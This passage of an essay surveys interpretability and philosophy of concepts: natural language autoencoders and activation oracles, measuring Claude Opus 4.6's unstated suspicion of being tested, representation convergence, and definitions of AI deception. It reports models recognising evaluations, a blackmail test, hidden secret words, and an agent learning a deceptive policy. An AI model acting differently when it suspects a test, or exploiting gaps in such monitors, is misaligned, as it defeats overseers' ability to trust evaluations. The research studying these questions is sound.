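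Denamganaï tested the distinction directly. In all 320 comparisons, an activation's own description led to a better reconstruction than the description of an activation from another conversation. Denamganaï also compared each description with a rival that changed a single claim, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original did better only 60.2% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance given 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. Denamganaï assumed that the verbaliser's original claims were true, which they often aren't, so some of the "false" rivals may have been no worse than the originals. But the test also compared the reconstructor's output with the actual activation, an advantage that no human reader has.

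Dingeto found similar results on the same kind of model. Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% noticeably changed the reconstruction when they were altered. This is a lower bound, because the method missed most cases of a topic that the activation was known to contain. Paraphrasing barely affected the reconstruction, but hiding the content words made it much worse, so it seems to depend on the general subject. A high score is therefore evidence that a passage concerned intellectual property, for example, but very weak evidence that it concerned trademarks.

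To fix this, Dingeto changes the model under study. During its training, small added classifiers predict chosen facts from its activations, and the model learns to keep those facts easy to read. In the artificial scenes, new verbalisers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. In a small pretrained language model, the verbalisers were right less than half the time, although an independent probe could check their claims. Someone must also choose the facts in advance, which removes one of the main attractions of an NLA.

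### Measuring a suspicion that nobody can observe

Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes writes that it seems to be in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated whether it also suspects this when it doesn't write it. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than in real use. They ran the verbaliser on 50 random tokens from each response and used a grading model to look for references to being evaluated in the resulting texts. They counted a response as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 texts contained such a reference.

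They couldn't compare the results with Claude's actual beliefs, so they changed the circumstances in ways that should raise or lower its suspicion:

| What the researchers did | Expected effect on the reading | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compared evaluations with real use | Higher on evaluations | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and 4% on a sample of real coding sessions |
| Pushed activations towards or away from a direction for being tested | Up or down to match | Moved as expected on all six evaluations tried |
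| Rewrote test prompts to be more realistic | Lower | Lower or equal on all 11 evaluations, with several differences small enough to be noise |

In seven of the ten evaluations with readings above 5%, Claude never mentioned a test in its written responses. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for the general public, reports a reading of 26% for a well-known set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% for ordinary conversations on the company's website.

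Psychologists often validate questionnaires in a similar way. They can't observe anxiety directly, but scores on a good measure of it should rise before an exam and fall afterwards. The method is sound if the exam affects anxiety and little else. Scores on a questionnaire that measured tiredness might also rise before an exam, so researchers would need a situation in which only one of the two changes.

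Šekrst and Geld argue that Anthropic's manipulations don't separate a belief from what usually accompanies it. A state that represents artificial prompts, or the format of a benchmark, would also be more active on evaluations and less active when they are rewritten to be realistic. Some of Anthropic's own examples support this argument. GPQA is a benchmark of difficult science questions, and the grader counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness of being evaluated. But it is possible to recognise a question as typical of a benchmark without believing you are being tested, as a tutor does when a student brings in an old exam paper. Similarly, the two coding sessions that make up the 4% were conversations about designing evaluations, so the reading there seems to have reflected the topic.

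The steering result is somewhat harder to explain by format, because the researchers found the direction by comparing two similar prompts, one with a statement that the model was being tested and one without. But the direction might represent the subject of testing rather than the belief that a test is under way. A more decisive experiment would compare conversations in which real users paste in old exam questions with natural-looking conversations in which an earlier detail reveals that it is a test. A belief in being tested should be stronger in the second group, and a response to format stronger in the first.

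The percentages don't estimate how strongly Claude suspects a test, or even how often it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that they have no evidence of calibration and that their rule about 50 tokens is arbitrary. If each token independently had a 0.5% chance of producing a reference to evaluation, the rule would count $1 - 0.995^{50} \approx 22\%$ of responses as aware. For the same model, the figure would be about 5% with 10 tokens per response and about 39% with 100.

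A low reading is also weak evidence that Claude suspects nothing. In a test that gave Claude an opportunity for blackmail, the NLA indicated suspicion less often than Claude wrote that it might be in an evaluation. The random tokens often missed the relevant passage, but even the tokens right next to Claude's written suspicion produced texts that didn't mention it. This test is one of the few cases where researchers had separate evidence of the suspicion.

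### Asking questions of an activation

An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it with questions whose answers they already know. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles can recover information that a model learned in later training and that does not appear in its input. One model had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it, and the oracle could name the word.

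An oracle has the same problem as the reporter in the diamond example. It is trained only on questions that researchers can answer, so it could learn to read the model's states or find some other way to get those answers right. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes two other ways. The oracle can recover the words near the activation and paraphrase them, or it can use its own general knowledge. Many of its apparent successes came from paraphrasing nearby words, and its answers were often too vague to be wrong. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* found that methods for putting activations into words can succeed at several standard tests without access to the model's internals.

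The wording of the question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings shifted the scores by up to 10%. A verbaliser receives no question, so unexpected content in its output is stronger evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the verbaliser's texts kept mentioning Russian long before the reply began. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. These examples supported the NLA's account independently of the reconstruction score.

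Researchers can also check an NLA independently by planting a fact in a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took models trained to keep a word secret, subtracted the original models' activations from theirs, and ran an NLA on the difference. The NLA recovered the word for most of the models. This shows an NLA can reveal something a model conceals, at least when the secret is a single word that training has made important to everything the model says.

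*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested for knowledge that nobody had planted in the model. A small Qwen model was given essays by people with nine different native languages and asked to name each writer's native language. It was asked similar questions about the age of bloggers and the period of old books. Under almost all of 32 phrasings, the model answered more accurately from an NLA's descriptions of its activations than from the passage itself. Paraphrase is unlikely to explain this, since the passage contains everything that a paraphrase could. The verbaliser may still have done some of the inference, since it is a further-trained copy of the same model and might have become better at guessing.

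Their test of reasons comes closer to what an auditor would want to know. The model saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the right answer, then one with the mark beside a wrong answer. When it got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the mark and asked again to see whether the mark had made the difference. They then tried to predict the result from the NLA's description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check claims of this kind about the model's own processing, but here the correct answer was known. Performance improved during the first 100 rounds of training but not afterwards, and none of the researchers' improvements to the method helped on this test. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

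With longer training, descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer, even as the reconstructions kept improving. We should expect this if the loss rewards any information that helps rebuild an activation, whether or not an auditor needs it.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final stage of training. A judge model compared the verbaliser's claims with the input, rewarding those it could verify and penalising those it could refute. This made claims about the input substantially more accurate, although using the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged. But the judge can't check claims about what the model being studied suspects or intends, so it neither rewards nor penalises them. A verbaliser could therefore do well in this training either by learning to describe activations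 truthfully or by learning to be careful only about the input.

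## Do different minds form the same concepts?

When several readings of a mind fit the evidence, interpreters have so far chosen between them based on their own expectations or, with an NLA, on Claude's. They could rely less on such expectations if minds that deal with the same world tended to form the same concepts. Someone who found a state in a machine that behaved like a concept of temperature could then expect it to be one, even if the machine was very unlike a person.

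### Minsky's counting machines

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1985) argued that aliens who could build spaceships would think enough like us to converse with us, if they wanted to. One of his reasons was that every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials, and can't manage these without some way to represent objects, causes and goals.

Minsky's other reason was an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. They wrote down the simplest possible computer programs one by one and watched what the first few thousand did. Most stopped, erased their input or got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all lengthened a string of symbols by one, again and again, which is a form of counting. Minsky concluded that a mind that tries simple ideas first will find counting early, and that any alternative is so much more complicated that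 the mind would reach it far later, if at all. He called this *sparseness*, and thought it should ease the worry that two people might mean different things by "green" and never notice. One of the two meanings would probably be vastly more complicated, so both people would have learned the simpler one.

Simplicity doesn't always leave one candidate, though. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, an agent that wants to win and plays well is about as simple as one that wants to lose and plays badly. Training a network also doesn't try programs in order of length, starting with the shortest. Barman and colleagues' networks, which failed on long sums, may have learned something that resembles arithmetic but isn't arithmetic. Minsky thought anything like that would be unthinkably complicated, but complexity is less of an obstacle for a network with a great many adjustable weights than for a short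 program.

Minsky called his own arguments very weak, and he expected sparseness to fail for complicated ideas, which come in many variants. Deception is presumably one of these ideas. People distinguish lying from bluffing, flattery and misleading silence, and another species might divide them differently.

### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) replaces the appeal to simplicity with a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but explain their observations with different hidden variables, or *latents*. The temperature of a gas is a latent because nobody sees it directly and it explains why measurements in different parts of a container agree.

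Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of what both agents observe, such as the detailed motion of the molecules in two distant regions of the container. A latent $\Lambda$ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation.* For someone who knows $\Lambda$, learning about one part reveals nothing more about the other: $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- *Redundancy.* Either part is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

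Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions. We can estimate it very precisely from either region, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one region by examining those in the other.

Suppose Alice's latent is natural and Bob's is any latent that mediates between the same two parts. Then, by the theorem, Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. Alice can calculate her latent from either $X_1$ or $X_2$, and the two answers are always equal. Given Bob's latent, the two parts are independent, so her two answers are independent as well. Two quantities can be both independent and always equal only if neither varies, so Alice's latent has only one possible value once Bob's is fixed.

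Natural latents are also the only latents with this guarantee. Bob could use the whole of $X_1$ as his latent, since someone who already knows $X_1$ can't learn anything more about $X_2$ from it. He could also use the whole of $X_2$. If Alice's latent has to be a function of whatever Bob picks, it has to be a function of $X_1$ and of $X_2$ separately, which is the redundancy condition.

Both results tolerate small errors. In one worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities nearly always match. Someone who has seen one batch has on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has on average at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's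 majority.

This answers part of Quine's challenge. Suppose two theories fit the same observations and one of them contains a natural latent. The other must then contain the same information, provided it explains how the two parts of the observations are connected. In the example of the diamond in the vault, a direct translator would exist if the diamond's position were a natural latent, but training might still produce the human simulator.

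The guarantee is limited because it allows any function of Bob's latent, however complicated. When Bob uses the whole of $X_1$, his latent is a list of molecular motions. The temperature is a function of that list, but we would hardly say that Bob has a concept of temperature. Someone who extracted it would be doing the physics rather than Bob, much as Sutter and colleagues' most complicated alignment maps did the computation rather than the network. The guarantee also runs in only one direction, so Alice can find her concept in Bob's latent, but unless his latent is natural too, it may contain a great deal that she can't express.

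The theorem doesn't resolve the inscrutability of reference, because it doesn't distinguish between variables that carry the same information, as "there is a rabbit" and "there is a rabbit stage" do.

The result assumes that Alice and Bob agree in their predictions about the two parts. It also assumes that they divide what they observe into the same parts, which already requires some shared outlook. An agent that sensed the gas on a very different scale might not divide it that way. Some sets of observations also have no natural latent. Deception looks like a poor candidate, because redundancy requires each part to reveal the lie, and a competent liar tries to make sure that nothing the listener can observe reveals it. The condition might hold if one part were the liar's private diary, but then the result depends largely on which observations are chosen.

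Wentworth and Lorell suggest, as an intuition, that many kinds of mind will settle on natural latents where they exist, since a natural latent is the smallest variable that carries everything one part reveals about another. Researchers can measure whether trained networks settle on the same concepts.

### Do networks converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data such as text and images, converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve. The name alludes to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, and in this analogy a photograph and its caption are both shadows of the same scene.

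The evidence came from 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. A vision model turns each picture into a list of numbers and a language model does the same for each caption. For picture $i$, let $N_a(i)$ be the $k$ pictures whose lists are most similar to its own, and let $N_b(i)$ be the $k$ items whose captions are most similar to its caption. The score is the share that the two sets have in common:

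$$s_i = \frac{|N_a(i) \cap N_b(i)|}{k}$$

With $k = 10$, a picture scores 0.3 if three of its ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Huh and colleagues found that the average score tended to be higher for better language models.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement with far larger collections. For one pair of models, the score at $k = 10$ fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. A small collection may contain few cars, so both models match a given car with the same ones. In a large collection, both models can find reasonable matches that differ. The vision model may find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Two vision models, or two language models, kept agreeing as the collection grew, so the measure alone doesn't explain the fall. Agreement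 between text and images also held up when the researchers set $k$ to 1% of the collection's size. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

Koepke and colleagues also found that the improvement with better language models levels off among recent ones. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the improvement continues when the captions are clean and informative, so poor captions may explain some of the plateau. But they also found that a text model and an image model agree much less than two text models or two image models do.

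Whether two models count as similar depends on the measure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes work by Gröger and colleagues, who corrected the scores for the similarity that large models show by chance. The upward trend in similarity then largely vanished for measures of the overall arrangement but survived for measures based on neighbours. The models' representations became more alike in which items were close to each other, but not in how close they were. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes treating each measure as a separate test and describing what two models share by listing the tests they pass.

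For labels, the level of detail at which two minds agree matters more than their average agreement score. If they agree that cars differ from dogs, that is somewhat reassuring about the label "dog". But deceiving someone and playing a role are much more alike, and the agreement between text and images breaks down for distinctions that fine.

### Matching without a dictionary

Representations in models of the same kind are similar enough to translate from one model to another. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied models that turn a passage of text into a single list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Two such models may give completely different lists for the same passage. Jha and colleagues trained a translator between pairs of models, using a million embeddings from each model. The two sets came from different passages, so the translator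 never saw both models' embeddings of the same text. They trained it to turn one model's embeddings into plausible embeddings for the other, to recover the original embeddings when translating back, and to keep the embeddings of similar passages similar.

The researchers then gave the translator embeddings of new passages and checked whether each translation was closer to the right embedding than to any of about 8,000 others. Across 20 pairings of five text models, the right embedding was the closest 82% to 100% of the time. The average cosine similarity between a translation and its target ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. Some pairings were easy because the two models derived from the same earlier model and their embeddings nearly matched before translation, but the method also worked where untranslated embeddings did no better than chance. It was much less reliable on hospital records, where the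 success rate ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the pairing, and with a model trained partly on images, where the rate never exceeded 72%. The researchers kept the best of several training runs because the training is unstable.

A smaller example shows how a match is possible without a dictionary. Suppose a machine has five states and we know only which ones are linked. We guess that they stand for a river, its left and right banks, a bridge and a boat, and that two states are linked when the things they stand for touch. The boat touches only the river, and the bridge touches only the banks.

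| State | Linked to | What it could stand for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | The river |
| 2 | 1 | The boat |
| 3 | 1, 5 | Either bank |
| 4 | 1, 5 | Either bank |
| 5 | 3, 4 | The bridge |

There are 120 ways to pair five states with five things, and only two of them preserve every link. State 1 must be the river because nothing else touches three things. But exchanging the two banks leaves every link in place, so the links alone can't determine which bank is which. More structure can help. If we add a tollhouse that stands on the left bank and touches the bridge, and a sixth state linked to states 3 and 5, then state 3 must be the left bank and only one pairing remains.

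Jha and colleagues' results suggest that text embeddings have few symmetries of this kind, because otherwise the translator would often have learned a mirror image of the correct translation. But the translator also relied on requirements that the researchers imposed. For one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91% to 0% when they dropped the requirement that similar passages stay similar, or when they instead dropped the requirement that a round trip recover the original. The river example also assumes that "linked" means "touches". If we can reinterpret the links as well as the states, Quine's proxy functions apply again, and more pairings become acceptable.

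A match of this kind also doesn't establish what either system's representations are about. Jha and colleagues could interpret the translated embeddings because they could feed English text into one of the two models. If they couldn't have done this with either model, they could still have learned which points correspond, but not what those points represent.

### Translating whales

*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, 2023) considers a harder case, translating whale communication. Whales may not talk about the same things as people, and their communication may not be structured like human language, so there may be no common structure to match. The proposed method instead uses a model of what would be plausible to say. It tries many candidate translators on a large collection of recordings and keeps the one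 whose English is most plausible overall.

A simplified calculation shows why this might work. Suppose that there are $N$ wrong translators and that each has a 10% chance of turning any given message into nonsense. The chance that at least one of them gets through $m$ messages without producing nonsense is at most

$$N \times 0.9^m$$

With a million wrong translators, 175 messages bring this down to about 1%. With a trillion, 306 messages are enough. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Goldwasser and colleagues proved bounds of this kind for two artificial models of language. In their results, errors become rarer as the language becomes more complex and as the two sides have more in common. A more complex language is easier to translate because a wrong translator has more opportunities to make a mistake.

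The calculation assumes that every wrong translator sometimes produces nonsense, but one that swaps "left" and "right" throughout might never do so. We also judge plausibility by our own standards, so the method is a form of charity applied to a whole collection of messages at once. If a whale often said things we would find bizarre, we would prefer a translator that made it sound sensible.

### Agreement among relatives

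Every network in the studies of convergence learned from text and captions that people wrote and photographs that people chose to take. When two newspapers print the same story from the same news agency, their agreement is not much evidence that the story is true. Likewise, two models may agree because the world has a structure that any mind would find, or because both learned the categories of the people who made their data. The scores that measure their agreement are the same in both cases.

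This makes human concepts a sensible first guess when interpreting current language models, whichever explanation is right. But it is little evidence about a mind that learned from something other than human writing. Koepke and colleagues mention the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who thought that each species lives in its own perceptual world, such as the tick's world of warmth or the bat's world of echoes. Language models are also moving away from human writing as their common source, to the extent that developers train them by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. In that training, an idea can help a model succeed whether or not anyone has written it down.

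### Concepts from a chess program

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched it for concepts that people lack.

They began with positions in which AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another. Let $z^+$ be its activation for a position on the preferred line and $z^-$ its activation for the corresponding position on the rejected one. They looked for a direction $v$ that satisfies

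$$v \cdot z^+ \geq v \cdot z^-$$

across many such pairs and that involves as few of the network's numbers as possible. They then discarded most of what they found. A direction counted as new only if AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than human games did. It counted as teachable only if a weaker version of the network, after training on positions that illustrated it, chose AlphaZero's moves more often in other positions of the same type.

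Four leading grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have made, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. The researchers taught the concepts by example, without defining them.

The study had only four players, and practice could explain some of their improvement. It is also unclear whether the players learned AlphaZero's concepts or human rules of thumb, such as looking harder at quiet moves, that happen to give the same answers in these puzzles. This is the "gavagai" problem again, with the human as the learner. And because the researchers kept only concepts that they could teach to another network, the study doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

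People can learn a concept even if no word they know translates it. Children learn their first words without translating them from another language, and the grandmasters seem to have learned something in a similar way.

### New words

Once people have learned such a concept, they need a name for it. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that researchers should coin new words for machine concepts that people want to learn and human concepts that they want to teach machines. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations and specific enough to convey something precise.

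They demonstrated the second use by adding a word to a language model's vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent that word. One new word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied. In a sequel with Oyvind Tafjord later that year, they asked models to explain what the new words meant. Some of the explanations contained ordinary English words that seem to people unrelated to the concept, but that affected the model's behaviour in a similar way to the new word when the researchers put them in a prompt. So even when a model explains a concept in familiar words, it may not be using them as people do.

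Calling a direction "blick" instead of "deception" avoids errors that come from what people associate with deception. But the direction's content remains just as uncertain. People who learn "blick" from the same 50 examples may apply it differently to the next one, and a regulator who is told that a model is engaging in "blick" will want to know whether that is a kind of lying.

### Could a mind be wholly untranslatable?

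Davidson thought there was a limit to how foreign a mind could be. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973), he argued against the idea that people from different cultures or scientific eras might have conceptual schemes so different that neither could express the other's thoughts. He held that two people share a scheme if their languages can be translated into each other, so a different scheme would be one we couldn't translate.

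Davidson argued that we can't make sense of a conceptual scheme that is largely true but can't be translated into our language. If nothing the Plutonians do translates into English, it is unclear why we should think they are speaking at all. If a Saturnian whose language we understand told us that she could translate Plutonian, we would have reason to wonder whether we had understood her. We could instead count a Plutonian theory as a language because it fits the evidence, but Davidson held that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory, so the Plutonian scheme would have to be largely true and yet untranslatable. We explain what makes a foreign sentence true by saying something like "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", where "snow is white" translates the German. Davidson concluded that we have no grasp of truth in a language that is independent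 of translating it.

AlphaZero poses some difficulty for Davidson's argument, because its wins give us evidence that it represents something about chess even before we translate any of its states. A state can also count as a representation because it improves play, whether or not anybody can put it into words. Davidson could answer that we recognise the wins only because we already share the board, the legal moves and the aim of the game with AlphaZero. If a machine shared nothing with us, we could not tell its successes from its failures. That seems right, and it means that AlphaZero's new concepts are a partial failure of translation against a shared background.

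Davidson's argument allows for partial failures of translation. He accepts that one language may have a simple word with no equivalent in another, and says we can make sense of such gaps when they are local, because we understand so much of what surrounds them. But he says we can't always tell a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs, as with the speaker who calls emeralds "blue".

A partial mismatch between a model's concepts and ours is the case that matters for safety. A model could share nearly all our concepts and converse perfectly well, yet have one state that no English word fits and that controls what it does when unobserved. Davidson concluded that we could never find another mind's concepts *radically* different from ours, but this doesn't rule out such a state.

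Davidson's argument also concerns languages, and activations may not be a language. Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, uses this argument against the suggestion that a language model builds a closed world of its own. Denson argues that we can recognise a chatbot's errors only because we understand most of what it writes as being about the world we live in. But he adds that there is neither translation nor failure of translation between the words and the underlying vectors, because a computer processing vectors isn't using a language, any more than a brain's chemistry is. If that is correct, Davidson's argument gives us reason to expect a model's sentences to be mostly intelligible, but no reason to expect the same of the activations that produce them.

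### Explanatory optimism

Interpretability researchers therefore need a further assumption, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to state. They call a machine's concept *alien* if it affects what the machine does but people can neither translate it nor come to understand it. If most of a model's important concepts were alien, interpretability would fail however good its methods became. The assumption, called the *principle of explanatory optimism*, is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within a certain class (the strong form), or most of it (the weak form).

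Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture and give no argument that it is true. They also don't specify the class, which makes the principle hard to test. If we met a concept that nobody could learn, an optimist could say that the mind that has it falls outside the class, just as Lewis could treat any counterexample to his credo as a sign of a missing constraint.

The grandmasters are a small piece of evidence for the principle, and natural latents give some reason to expect common ground wherever they exist. But the weak form would be too weak for some purposes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that "most" might refer to the share of variance explained, and rare situations contribute little to that share. Someone could understand 99% of a model's behaviour by this measure without understanding what it does in the one situation an auditor is worried about.

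The strong form covers those situations, but it allows people as much time as they need, along with good explanations and memory aids. Four of the world's best chess players needed worked examples to learn a handful of AlphaZero's ideas. An operator deciding whether to stop a model may have only a few seconds to understand what it is doing.

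## What would it be to lack a concept of deception?

AlphaZero seems to have chess concepts that people don't, and a machine could also lack some human concepts, such as deception. Learning that a powerful AI system had no concept of deception would be reassuring if it meant the system couldn't deceive anyone. Whether it would mean that depends on what deception is and what it takes to have a concept of it.

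### From intentions to signals

The Oxford English Dictionary defines deceiving someone as causing them to believe what is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* explains why many philosophers want a narrower definition. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. She has caused a false belief, but only by accident. The traditional definition is that to deceive is to *intentionally* cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false.

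A deceiver doesn't have to say anything false. If Trofim distrusts Pavel, Pavel can truthfully say he is going to Pinsk so that Trofim will conclude he is going to Minsk. The philosopher Thomas Carson held that a deceiver also doesn't have to think the belief he causes is false. Suppose Michael doesn't know whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Carson's definition counts this as deception because Michael intentionally caused a false belief that he didn't share.

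Biologists want the concept of deception to cover creatures that probably have no intentions of this kind. The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* describes a predator that evolves to imitate the mating flash of its prey. The prey takes the flash for a mate's, approaches, and is eaten. On a *functional* definition this is deception, because the signal misleads the receiver to the sender's benefit.

A definition of deception that requires the deceiver to benefit can be both too narrow and too broad. In IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception*, you ask a robot butler "How do I look?" and it answers "Very nice". If the butler said this only to spare your feelings, the definition may not cover it. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, objects that functional definitions also cover perfectly cooperative signals. For example, a bird might have a single alarm call for hawks and snakes. When it calls at a snake,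 its flock also becomes wrongly more confident that there is a hawk, but the caller and the flock all benefit from fleeing. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, drop the benefit requirement and instead require that the deceptive state have the function of causing misinformation. This excludes the alarm call if its function is to warn.

AI researchers often choose a functional definition of deception for the same reason biologists do. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves intent out of its definition because the field hasn't settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models.

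### A definition for machines

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (2023) kept intention in their definition but defined it by behaviour. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it, there are three conditions for one agent, $S$, to deceive another, $T$, about a claim $\phi$:

1. $T$ makes a decision that $S$ intentionally caused.
2. $T$ believes $\phi$, which is false.
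3. $S$ doesn't believe $\phi$.

An agent *believes* $\phi$ if it acts as though it had observed that $\phi$ is true and would have acted differently had it observed that $\phi$ is false. It *intentionally causes* an outcome if it chose its policy for the sake of that outcome, meaning roughly that it would be willing to choose a different policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. $S$ is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only $S$ can see which. $S$ either defends or retreats, and then $T$, who wants to attack only a weak opponent, decides whether to attack. $S$ gets 2 points for not being attacked, and 1 point for doing what suits its type, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. In equilibrium, $S$ always defends and $T$ attacks only if $S$ retreats. The payoffs to a weak $S$ show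 why:

| | $T$ attacks if $S$ retreats | $T$ never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ defends | 2 | 2 |
| $S$ retreats | 1 | 3 |

A weak $S$ defends because this prevents an attack, and it would retreat if $T$ were never going to attack, so it intentionally causes $T$'s decision not to attack. $T$ acts as though it had seen that $S$ is strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that $S$ is weak, so $T$ falsely believes that $S$ is strong. $S$ doesn't believe that it is strong, because it would defend whether it was strong or weak. By the same test, $S$ doesn't believe that it is weak either. This is odd for an agent that can see its own type, but the definition doesn't require $S$ to believe that it is weak.

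None of this requires $S$ to represent what $T$ believes. When Sahbane and colleagues trained a simple agent on this game by trial and error, with nothing to discourage deception, it learned the deceptive policy. An agent can learn such a policy just by learning which moves earn reward. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes being able to apply the definition without access to a system's internal representations as an advantage for researchers. This also means a system can meet the definition without having any concept of deception.

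The traditional definition makes it much harder for a system to deceive without having the concept of deception. Someone who intends to cause a belief that they know to be false must be able to think about other people's beliefs and about falsehood, which are the main ingredients of the concept. So whether a system can do this depends partly on the definition we choose.

### Four tests for having a concept

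There are at least four ways to test whether a system has a concept of deception:

- *Sorting.* It can distinguish Pavel's trick from Steffi's accident, and a lie from a joke.
- *Inference.* From "Michael deceived Gertrude about the bridge", it concludes that Gertrude has a false belief about the bridge.
- *Combination.* It can use the concept in new thoughts, such as "Gertrude only pretended that Michael had deceived her". Gareth Evans, who raised the problem of the white rabbits, held that anyone who can think that Michael is deceitful and that Gertrude is tired must also be able to think that Gertrude is deceitful.
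- *A distinct internal state.* Something inside the system stands for deception.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives detailed criteria for when a model has a feature for a concept such as deception. The feature should respond to deception however a text describes it, and should reach its strongest activations only for deception. It should also help cause the model's behaviour in cases that involve deception. On some theories, a concept must also be something that can be applied correctly or incorrectly, so the feature would be in error if it responded to an honest mistake.

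A system can pass some of these tests and fail others. An email filter may sort fraudulent messages from honest ones very accurately, and a single number inside it may record the result. But the filter can't infer that a victim of fraud has a false belief, or form any other thought about fraud.

Language models can define a concept correctly and still fail to apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after a correct definition, they misclassified over a quarter of examples (guessing would misclassify half) and failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit one. OpenAI's GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that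 they didn't.

These models are now old, and their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. But Mancoridis and colleagues' explanation still matters for testing. A good definition is strong evidence that a person understands a concept, because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will give the wrong definition and make the same mistake when writing haikus. If a machine can misunderstand in other ways, a short exam designed for people may not reveal it. A machine might also fail the exam and still have enough of the concept to use it.

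Failing to find a distinct internal state is particularly weak evidence that a system lacks the concept. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* gives the example of a chess program that searches through possible moves and may know that one is better than another without storing this in any one place, because the knowledge consists in how the search works. The essay also uses the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the University is. A system's grasp of deception might similarly consist in how its simpler abilities work together.

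The question of whether a machine has a concept of deception may not have a yes-or-no answer. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) argues that having a concept is a matter of degree and proposes a measure based on information theory. For example, a child who calls every false statement a lie, including honest mistakes, has part of the concept of lying. Anyone who claims that a machine lacks the concept of deception should therefore say how much of the concept it would need to count as having it.

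### The plover and the novelist

Having the concept and deceiving people are different things, and all four combinations seem possible:

| | Deceives | Doesn't deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Has the concept | A swindler | An honest novelist writing about a swindler |
| Lacks the concept | A plover that feigns a broken wing | A pocket calculator |

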